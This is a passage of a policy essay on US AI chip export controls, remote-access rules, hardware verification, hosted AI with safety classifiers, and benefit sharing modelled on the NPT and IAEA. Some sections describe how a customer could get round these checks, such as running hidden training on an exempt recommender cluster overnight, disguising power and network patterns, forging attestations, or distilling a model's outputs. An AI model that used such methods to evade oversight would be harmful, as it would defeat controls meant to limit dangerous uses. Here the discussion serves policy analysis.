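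This comes closer to a civilian licence than the earlier thresholds did, but a laboratory in the United States can confirm only what a chip can do. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, BIS depends on the buyer to report honestly who is using them. The 50 percent limit also may not restrict much, since Nvidia could ship 500,000 H200s to China if it shipped a million to American customers.

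In late February 2026, Nvidia said the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. China has a reason to refuse them, because each H200 order takes a sale away from a Chinese chipmaker.

### A quota for each country

A year earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had tried to limit how many chips most countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import without a quota, according to Khaleej Times. Countries under US arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions. Most others could each import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or 49,899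 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip.

Each of these countries had the same quota regardless of population, so India would have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Singapore one for every 120. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States to align its export controls and security standards with American ones. Large cloud companies could also get an exemption by meeting security requirements. Divyansh Kaushik, an adviser quoted by Khaleej Times, said the caps were "specifically designed" to push companies towards this approved status, which would let American officials see who was using the chips. The United States was therefore using the quota partly as a bargaining tool, much as it uses access to reactors to get other countries to accept controls on enrichment.

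The rule protected civilian users by exempting small orders. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without needing a licence or drawing on its country's quota. Officials said most orders fell below this level, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

The exemption probably would have covered most hospitals, but only because they buy few chips. An unlisted military contractor could have bought just as many. Ten front companies buying 1,700 chips each would have had 17,000 between them, about a third of a national quota, if nobody noticed that they had the same owner. Above the exemption, a national health service and a defence ministry would have shared one allowance, and the government would have decided which got chips first.

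Nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The formal repeal in November 2026 also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, so American policy now relies even more on controlling chips.

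### From buying chips to renting them

A rule based only on where chips are shipped is easy for a multinational company to avoid. A Chinese firm could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, buy chips there and use them on the parent company's behalf. Since November 2023, BIS has therefore required licences for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the subsidiary operates (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that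 it did.

Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them from data centres in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and in the National Law Review's view, supplying computing power to China was a main reason. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It already had doubts in 2023, when it asked the public how it should treat cloud services, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports.

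BIS closed most of this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. Its stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

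The rule relies mainly on an end-use control, which applies based on who will use an item and for what, whatever country it is shipped to. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, are enough to exceed this threshold. The embargoed group has more than 20 members. China is the obvious target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe.

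According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council wrote the rule, and they clearly meant to prevent evasion. The rule combines the access at linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also counts customers from unrestricted countries if they are training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. If a data centre starts renting to restricted companies after it has installed its chips, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even though the chips have not moved.

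An exporter supplying a data centre must now be able to show how the data centre screens its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. This gives data centres a strong reason to answer, but it does not guarantee that their answers are accurate.

A rule based on the customer spares civilian users almost everywhere else. A German car maker, for example, can rent as many chips as it likes. But the rule treats a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese missile manufacturer alike once they need enough computing power to reach the threshold, although a case-by-case licence review may favour the hospitals. Katten applies the threshold to one restricted company's access, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) applies it to the combined access of all such companies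 at a data centre. If WilmerHale is right, a hospital renting 50 chips could exceed the limit because a large Chinese retailer rents from the same operator.

The rule still has gaps. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated data centres and run separate jobs at each, though it would have trouble combining the chips in one training run without making them "linked". Data centres inside the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, according to the National Law Review, because nobody exports their chips.

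Its legal basis is uncertain too. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export controls (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill had not become law when BIS acted. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but then used such powers without the new law.

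BIS also maintains that some of these rentals were never legal. It reads the 2023 rule as covering any case where a restricted company was the buyer behind a shipment or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rented 600 of them to a Chinese company, the rental would total about 9.5 million TPP. That is below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading the supplier still needed a licence. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals "contestable", and companies that relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud computing will probably challenge them.

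### Six countries that need licences again

The November 2026 rule kept some country limits. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

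BIS can add other countries. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

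No licence is needed in the five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a Malaysian hospital, but if the hospital wanted to own the same chips, its supplier would need a licence, even though the hospital would use them for the same patients. The exemption favours American business and owners whom American officials can supervise more easily.

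The rules are less strict for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Suppliers need a licence there too, but Holland & Knight report an exception for transactions involving only approved organisations. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS presumes it will approve licence applications for other sales. These terms build on a separate July 2026 rule that gave the UAE favourable treatment.

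### The exemption for shopping and social media

The November 2026 rule makes one explicit exception for a civilian use. A data centre may give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP without triggering the licence requirement if those companies use it only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos that appear next on a social network. Chinese companies with many users abroad, such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are likely to benefit most.

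The definition that Holland & Knight quote requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest the goods, services or content a business offers its users. It must do this based on what users have done or bought before, or on the features of the items themselves. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. Asianet Newsable adds that a system is also excluded if it contains a model that can generate new content.

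To use the exemption, the supplier has to file an online report with BIS. According to Katten, the report includes the customer, the amount of TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. Katten also found an apparent contradiction: the introduction to the rule says that operators already serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Companies will want BIS to clarify this before they invest in a large cluster.

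The definition is at least clearer than India's promise to Canada and the United States that it would use its CIRUS reactor for peaceful purposes, because that promise did not define "peaceful". An operator that used exempt chips to train a chatbot could not easily claim that it had misunderstood the rule.

Proving that an operator uses the chips for nothing else is much harder. Demand for recommendations falls while users sleep, and the same chips could then train a language model. At 40 percent of peak speed, an exempt cluster of 10,000 H100s with six idle hours every night could perform about 8.5 × 10²² operations in that time. Over 234 nights, that adds up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly what it took to train GPT-4. The supplier could have correctly reported the customer and the amount of TPP to BIS without ever learning about the training.

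The distinction between ranking and generating is also becoming less clear. In 2024, engineers at Meta described a recommender built much like a language model. It predicts a user's next action from earlier ones, as a chatbot predicts the next word, but it can still only be used for ranking. A shop that used a language model to read product descriptions, however, would have a system capable of writing text, and might lose the exemption even if it never used the system to write.

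Many useful civilian systems don't qualify for the exemption. Kaushik listed a global chatbot, real-time fraud detection and personalised recommendations as examples of what 50,000 H100s could support, but the exemption covers only the recommendations. A bank's fraud detector doesn't qualify because it filters payments and does not suggest anything to customers. Medical software that ranks patients by risk fails for the same reason, and software that drafts a report on an X-ray fails because it generates text.

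In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* named health care and education among the main benefits of AI, citing remote patient monitoring and virtual learning systems as examples. Yet the exemption now covers a program that recommends shoes to students but not a virtual tutor that writes explanations for them. BIS could defend this choice, since a model that writes fluent explanations can serve many purposes, including military ones, and a narrow shoe recommender is hard to redirect. The exemption therefore covers a use that BIS considers relatively safe and gives no extra weight to uses with greater social value.

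However, a recommender that has learned to rank videos by a viewer's past behaviour could, with different data, help the police rank people for surveillance, one of the dangers BIS named in 2023. The word "commercial" legally excludes that use.

### What each allowance could train

The allowances in these rules are easier to compare as training runs. The total number of operations is

Operations = N × R × U × t,

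where N is the number of chips, R is the peak number of operations per second, U is utilisation, or the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and t is the time in seconds. For an H100, R is about 989.5 × 10¹². Large training runs often reach a utilisation of around 40 percent, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds. One chip therefore performs about 3.08 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.

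The table applies this to the Diffusion Rule's two allowances and the November 2026 threshold, and compares the results with the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

| Allowance | Approximate number of H100s | Operations in 90 days | Share of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country quota, 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 times |
| Small order, 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ | 26 percent |
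| Remote access, 12 million TPP | 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 12 percent |

A country with the full quota could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in less than 12 days. With 750 chips, the same training would take about 780 days, so the current threshold is a serious obstacle to training a leading model from scratch.

It is less of an obstacle to training a good model. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which 750 H100s could do in about 128 days. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, as in the earlier illustration, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations would need 1.25 × 10²⁴ four years later, and the same chips could train it in seven weeks.

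A weapons laboratory may not need to train a leading model. It could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and fine-tune it on its own documents. At this speed, 750 H100s would take about 20 seconds to fine-tune the previous section's example model, which has 100 billion weights, on 10 million tokens, though preparing the data would take far longer.

This allowance would also serve traditional weapons research well. In 2012 the United States installed a supercomputer called Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to simulate its nuclear weapons. Its peak speed was about 20,000 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, the kind that such simulations normally use. The peak for 750 H100s on the same numbers is about 50,000 trillion. Real simulations would run much more slowly than the peak, as they did on Sequoia.

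A hospital could use the 750 chips just as productively, fine-tuning a model on its own records and running it on up to about 130 billion tokens a day, far more than its doctors would need. The limit would affect a company that wanted to offer the same service to a whole country, or a research institute that wanted to train a large biological model. Both projects are civilian, but the limit would restrict them because of their size, as it would an equally large military project.

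None of the numbers separates civilian from military work. An allowance large enough for a hospital's daily needs is also large enough for many weapons projects. A lower limit would stop some of those projects but would begin to affect ordinary hospitals too. The significant quantity for uranium has a clearer basis because it reflects how much material a bomb needs.

### Checking use on the chip and in the data centre

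Researchers have proposed several ways to build checks into the hardware, the simplest of which verifies location. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip licensed for Malaysia was no longer there. It would not help when a Chinese company rents the chip in Malaysia, which is the problem the November 2026 rule is meant to solve.

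In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a way to check what AI chips had been used to train. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. An inspector would later pick some chips at random, and the owner would have to produce the data, code and earlier weights that led to the fingerprinted weights. The inspector could then repeat a small part of the training on a trusted computer to see whether the results matched.

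This could help enforce the recommender exemption, because training a language model would leave traces that no recommender could produce. The inspector would still need to sample enough chips. Suppose an operator uses 10 percent of its chips for a forbidden job, a quarter of the time. A check of one random chip at one random moment has a 2.5 percent chance of finding the job. For a 99 percent chance, the inspector would need about 180 such checks, assuming that a check never misses the job when the chip is running it. That is practical if chips keep the records automatically, but very laborious if people have to visit.

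A regulator could also approve programs in advance. Some processors can already sign a statement identifying the software they started with, so that a customer can trust a rented machine. BIS could require a similar statement showing that a cluster had run only an approved recommender. But companies change their recommenders constantly, so BIS would have to keep approving new versions or allow some unapproved changes. An owner with physical possession of the chips might also find a way to forge the statements.

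Without any new hardware, data centre operators could spot a training run hidden in a cluster that is supposed to serve a shopping app. A large training run makes thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in a regular rhythm, whereas a recommender's workload rises and falls with users' daily activity. Both patterns show up in power use and network traffic, though a careful customer could try to disguise the training run.

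These methods can establish where a chip is, how heavily it is being used and, with enough access, which program it is running. They reveal much less about the program's purpose. A company that trains a model to design proteins may want to make vaccines or toxins, and the program, power use and network traffic could be almost identical in both cases. To find out which, an inspector would have to read the training data or the users' requests, and a drug company would be reluctant to show either to a foreign government.

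## Supplying AI's benefits without the hardware

A country that buys reactor fuel gets electricity without owning an enrichment plant. Hosted access to AI works similarly, in that the customer gets a model's answers while the provider keeps the chips and weights. The main weakness of chip exports is that the seller has to find out what a distant buyer is doing with the chips. Hosted access avoids this because the provider runs every job itself.

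Some American strategists would divide AI work between countries in a similar way. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) recommends keeping the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying other partners with smaller amounts of compute. She also wants to give those partners useful applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own advanced training centres. Nuclear suppliers similarly hoped that fuel guarantees would weaken the case for national enrichment plants.

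### What the provider sees

Suppose a hospital in Kenya wants a model to summarise patients' records. It applies for an account with an American provider, which can check the hospital's name, country and payment details and refuse the application. If the provider accepts, the hospital's software sends it each record with an instruction to summarise it. Encryption protects the record in transit, but the provider's servers normally have to decrypt it before the model can process it.

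Before the model answers, the provider can use a program called a classifier to estimate how likely the request is to be dangerous, and block the request if the estimated likelihood is too high. The model may also refuse because of its training. If it answers, it writes one token at a time, so another classifier can check the text as it appears and stop it partway through. The provider can also keep records and look for patterns, since questions that look harmless individually may be worrying when taken together. It can suspend a single account or every account in a country.

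The hospital gets its summaries without receiving a copy of the weights. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) discusses this "structured access" as a way to spread AI while limiting the risk. The provider can enforce its rules of use and restrict how far customers modify the model's behaviour.

An AI provider that keeps the hardware has more control than any seller of reactor fuel, but it has to guess customers' purposes from their words. It can't see what a customer does with an answer, and it may not know who is behind an account. A question about a toxic compound reads the same whether it comes from a factory's safety officer or from someone planning an attack.

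Customers who receive only a model's answers can still acquire some of its ability. Egan notes that, unless the provider has protected against it, a developer can use an existing model's outputs to train a comparable one with a fraction of the original compute, a process called distillation. Spent reactor fuel poses a similar problem, since a customer who bought only electricity also ends up with plutonium. Providers can watch for customers who collect outputs on a large scale, though legitimate businesses may do this too.

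Customers who use hosted AI have to accept that the provider can see their data. Vaynman and Volpe expected states to refuse inspections of AI because inspectors would see too much, and a hosting provider sees a great deal without any inspection. The hospital can remove names from its records before sending them. Engineers can also build systems that hide a customer's data from the data centre's operator, but then any safety check has to run inside the part the operator can't see, and the provider loses much of its ability to investigate.

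### One model with different safeguards

A provider can offer the same model to different customers on different terms. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions to selected users.

Supplying AI without the hardware is closer to the peaceful nuclear explosion service planned in Article V of the NPT than to selling low-enriched fuel. That fuel cannot produce a nuclear explosion, even if its owner guards it poorly. A restricted model's weights can still do the work its provider restricts, so separating civilian from military uses depends on the provider's classifiers, the model's training and the choice of customers. The safety of the Article V service would likewise have depended on who kept the explosive devices.

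Judging each request separately takes few resources, but when harmful requests are rare, even a good classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical case, a provider receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless.

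A false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would be tolerable for most users, but the mistakes won't fall evenly. If they all fall on the 1 percent of requests that come from fields such as virology and network security, the service will refuse half of those users' 10,000 daily requests. A vaccine laboratory could find the service nearly useless while the provider truthfully reported that it almost never refused a harmless question.

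Anthropic published one measurement of both kinds of error in early 2025, using an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of artificial attempts to get dangerous information from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computing. The results are encouraging, but the company was testing its own product, and few ordinary conversations come from virologists. A more useful test for civilian benefit would measure refusals among hospitals, laboratories and security teams in several languages.

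Cyber requests are especially hard to judge by their content, because an engineer protecting a power company looks for the same software flaws as an attacker would. Providers can instead judge the customer, as governments do when they license exports, and give the full functions only to selected users. A vetted power company can then get help that the provider would refuse to a stranger.

Someone still has to vet applicants, and an American company can check a bank in Chicago more easily than a ministry in Accra. Foreign applicants have no treaty right to be considered, and even a treaty right may not help them much, since the service promised in Article V of the NPT was never provided. Dennis and colleagues think it might be possible to share AI while leaving out the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be difficult and warn that what remains might be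 of limited benefit.

### Who would give what to whom

Companies already sell hosted access to AI wherever they expect to make money. Benefit sharing gives some of AI's gains to states that accept limits or lack the technology, in the form of money, services, compute or expertise. Most proposals are part aid and part bargain, and they differ in what the recipient must do in return.

O'Keefe (2024) proposes in *Chips for Peace* that member countries combine benefit sharing with domestic regulation and controls on non-members. The countries that stand to gain most from AI would have to pay for programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the best hardware and software.

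O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, acknowledges that nobody yet knows what a fair scheme would look like. He wants recipients to help design it and to choose what they receive. The options he lists include cheaper access to hosted models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local experts, and cash.

In the podcast interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), O'Keefe suggested building data centres in recipient countries, large enough to run models but too small to train leading ones. He also contrasted AI with deep-sea minerals, which governments have to divide among recipients, whereas another copy of a model costs almost nothing.

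The chips to run that copy do cost money. In the earlier example, a country whose 100 million citizens each use 10,000 tokens a day needed nearly 8,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $240 million, excluding the building and electricity. That is more than twice the annual target of the IAEA's technical cooperation fund.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with a double mandate modelled on the IAEA's. The agency would set safety standards and check compliance, and it would also promote research and access, for example by training people, building computing infrastructure and supporting projects for the public good. Countries that complied could import the best chips. The agency could then offer countries benefits as well as inspect them, but the IAEA's history suggests that governments may fund the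 inspections and leave the assistance to voluntary contributions.

Belfield reports that before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, France's national AI commission suggested, among other measures, a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries.

Dennis and colleagues set out the widest range of options, which they divide into sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money made from AI. The table compares some of these options by how much control the supplier would keep.

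| What the recipient gets | What it can do | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Train and run its own models | Almost nothing after delivery |
| Time on a cloud computer | Train and run models within agreed limits | All future use |
| Hosted access to a model | Use the model under the provider's rules | All future use |
| An open-weight model | Run and adapt its own copy, given enough compute | Nothing |
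| Money | Buy whatever it needs most | Future payments |

Money is the most flexible way to share AI's benefits, since a poor country can spend it on a power line or a vaccination programme, which it might reasonably prefer to a chatbot. But this depends on donors keeping their word. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. One proposal would have AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits, because a promise is easier to make before the money exists.

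AI companies could charge less in poor countries, but they have often charged the same price everywhere. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide. That is $240 a year, at least a fifth of average income per person in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. A company that cut its price there would have to stop customers in rich countries from buying at the lower rate, and it might already be losing money.

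In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warned that current AI development could exclude billions of people from its benefits, and that AI governance lacked systematic mechanisms to address this. The United States has since built a more systematic mechanism, though for a different purpose.

### Pax Silica and the export programme

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI. Eleven countries signed at the start. The members contribute what American companies need. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, Japan and South Korea bring chip manufacturing, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and money. The Netherlands and Taiwan take part but have not signed.

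In return, members get "concierge" services, which help them buy American AI products. These fit with the Commerce Department's American AI Export Program, which promotes packages covering everything from chips to applications. The United States is therefore offering more than hosted access. A partner may have the hardware on its soil, but Americans may still control it, because the November 2026 licence rules favour American operators in several countries.

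Neither programme closely resembles the NPT. Pax Silica selects countries for what they can supply, so a country with no minerals, factories or capital has little to bargain with, however willing it is to accept safety rules. The members mostly receive help with a purchase. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, could make such purchases easier for poorer countries. But Dennis and colleagues report that it authorised less than $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

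The Atlantic Council finds that the programme falls short even by its own standards. Foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the export packages, which makes the packages less attractive to countries that want their own firms to gain experience. In February 2026 a White House official announced a scheme to include partners' companies, but the Commerce Department's guidance in March did not mention it. The Atlantic Council would also like the coalition to pay for mineral processing in the countries that mine the minerals, so that they do more than export ore and import AI.

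Some partners are receiving large amounts of AI hardware. Egan describes a May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates that included plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Emirates had energy and capital to offer, and the United States had reason to fear they might otherwise work with China.

### When sharing prevents a race

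A leader may also share technology to stop a rival from racing to catch up. Stafford and Trager (2022) model this possibility formally in *The IAEA Solution*. In the model, two states pursue "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes their strategic position, and one starts ahead. Neither knows how many discoveries the breakthrough will take.

In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a discovery with probability ν. It also causes an accident with probability φ, and each accident costs both states λ, whoever caused it. A discovery by the leading state is the breakthrough with probability θ. At the end of the period, the leader decides how much of its knowledge to share.

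Each unit of knowledge is worth α per period, split equally if both states have it. If only the leader has it, the leader gets all of α. The first state to reach the breakthrough gains τ in every later period, while the other loses κ. Future gains are discounted by a factor δ for each period of delay.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something short of the breakthrough, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard still gains new knowledge, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, they stop cooperating for good.

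The deal holds only if each state does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4, and accidents cost each state an average of 0.25 for every period of research by either side. Consider a laggard so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning. A discovery would still give it 0.45 in every later period, which is worth

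0.45 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 8.55

today. Since research succeeds 40 percent of the time, a period of research brings in 3.42 on average and costs 1.25 including accidents. This laggard will keep researching however far behind it falls, unless it gets a deal.

The leader, however, has little reason to offer one, and would break the deal. It gains the same 8.55 by keeping a discovery to itself, and the race that follows would reduce its payoff by only about 6.4 through accidents and lost advantage, because such a distant rival will almost certainly lose.

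In this example, cooperation works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When they reduce κ, the penalty for losing, from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share however far behind the laggard is. Higher stakes can make a bargain easier because a leader with more to lose will give up more to prevent a race.

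If ordinary discoveries are worth little (α below about 0.33, with the other numbers unchanged), a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between the states, because both gain too much by breaking it.

The bargain can sometimes hold even when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager find cases where a laggard could do research in secret but chooses not to, because it will receive the leader's older discoveries anyway and either the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious harm.

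They also conclude that the leader could sometimes simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But under a payment deal the gap keeps growing, and the laggard may eventually fall too far behind to threaten a race, at which point the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this would break the deal shortly before then, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal may never start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to resume the race.

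Hosted access looks more like a payment, because the customer gets the use of a model but learns little about how to build one. The customer may therefore fall further behind each year and have less leverage if the provider raises its price or leaves. O'Keefe wants benefit sharing to be "robust to their defection", so that a recipient cannot quit the agreement and keep the chips and weights. That makes sharing safer for the supplier but leaves the recipient unprotected if the supplier defects.

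### Does the model fit AI?

Stafford and Trager offer the NPT as evidence that such bargains can work. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within about a decade then insisted on access to civilian technology, and the superpowers added it. This fits the model fairly well, but they acknowledge an objection from another scholar, Swango, who argues that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping countries that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. The dates on which countries got their first power reactors support Swango's argument. Civilian help was probably important for getting the treaty signed, but for many years it was a weak reward for membership.

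Sharing something useful without helping the recipient toward the dangerous capability is harder with AI than with nuclear technology. A nuclear supplier could explain how to run a reactor without explaining how to enrich uranium. In the model, ordinary AI discoveries and the breakthrough lie on the same research path, so every discovery shared brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough in absolute terms. Only the laggard's promise not to do research keeps it from going the rest of the way, and giving up AI research would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up bombs.

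The model also assumes that knowledge is safe once the leader has tested it. That may be true of a method for preventing accidents, but it is less plausible for an AI model that can help someone attack a computer network, because the danger comes from the user. A companion paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), finds that if the two states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state has little ability of its own, the trailing state will not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Helping it catch up could therefore add to the danger.

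The contest is also not just between two governments. Private companies make most of the discoveries, and Stafford and Trager account for this only by assuming that each state has better access to its own companies' work. A government might promise to share a discovery that a company wants to keep secret. Other countries could also join the race, or sell the trailing state the technology it had agreed not to develop.

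The model still helps identify which countries a strategic bargain would serve. China can credibly threaten to compete, so the United States might gain from a deal with it, although that deal would also be the hardest to sell in Washington. Most countries cannot train a leading AI model and pose no such threat, so a country leading the race would offer them nothing if it cared only about winning. They will receive benefits only if the supplier wants customers, minerals or diplomatic support, or thinks sharing is right.

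### A supplier that can withdraw

A government that builds its health service around a hosted model gives the provider, and the provider's government, a way to put pressure on it. Dennis and colleagues worry that leading states could wait until other countries depend on their AI and then threaten to revoke it. They also describe how a state could restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. The country quotas of January 2025 worked partly like this. The United States has abandoned the quotas, but Egan thinks they showed other nations that it was able and willing to control their access to compute. She notes that even close allies have called for alternatives.

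Losing access to an AI service is a greater risk than losing a supply of nuclear fuel in one respect, because the customer cannot build up a reserve. A power reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can keep spare fuel, but an AI service stops on the day the provider ends it.

A country can reduce the damage from a cutoff by using several providers and keeping a weaker model on its own machines. But if all the providers are American, one government can still order all of them to stop. A closer equivalent of the IAEA's fuel bank would be a neutral operator that held encrypted weights and reserved chips and kept the service running if a supplier withdrew it for political reasons. The operator could maintain the same safeguards. However, suppliers may be unwilling to trust it with their most valuable files, and it would need regular updates to avoid offering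 an obsolete model.

### Records, languages and connections

Many countries could not host the service even if a provider agreed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. Elsewhere, an organisation usually has to choose between running a small model on ordinary servers and sending its data abroad, and the law may forbid sending medical or tax records abroad. Local data centres of the kind O'Keefe suggests would help, provided the operator answers to local courts as well as to its home government.

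Language affects both how useful a model is and how well its safeguards work. Dennis and colleagues note that most leading models work best in English, and they see local development as a way to get systems suited to a region's languages, diseases and farming. A provider can improve its model in Swahili, but it decides when the market justifies the work. The classifiers it uses to block harmful requests may also make more mistakes in languages for which it has few examples. They could wrongly block more requests from a clinic using one of those languages than from an English-speaking clinic, and also miss more requests from criminals in the same country.

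Even good access to AI does little for people without an internet connection. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that only 37 percent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They therefore consider spending on basic digital infrastructure a promising form of benefit sharing that governments could start immediately. Such spending also carries little security risk, because a rural mobile network does not bring a country closer to building a dangerous model.

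### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models remove the risk that a supplier will withdraw access, because nobody can take back a file that a country already has. For this reason, Gomes considers them one of the main routes to AI for the Global South. A ministry that could never train a large model can download a smaller one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own language and laws, without showing its records to a foreign company.

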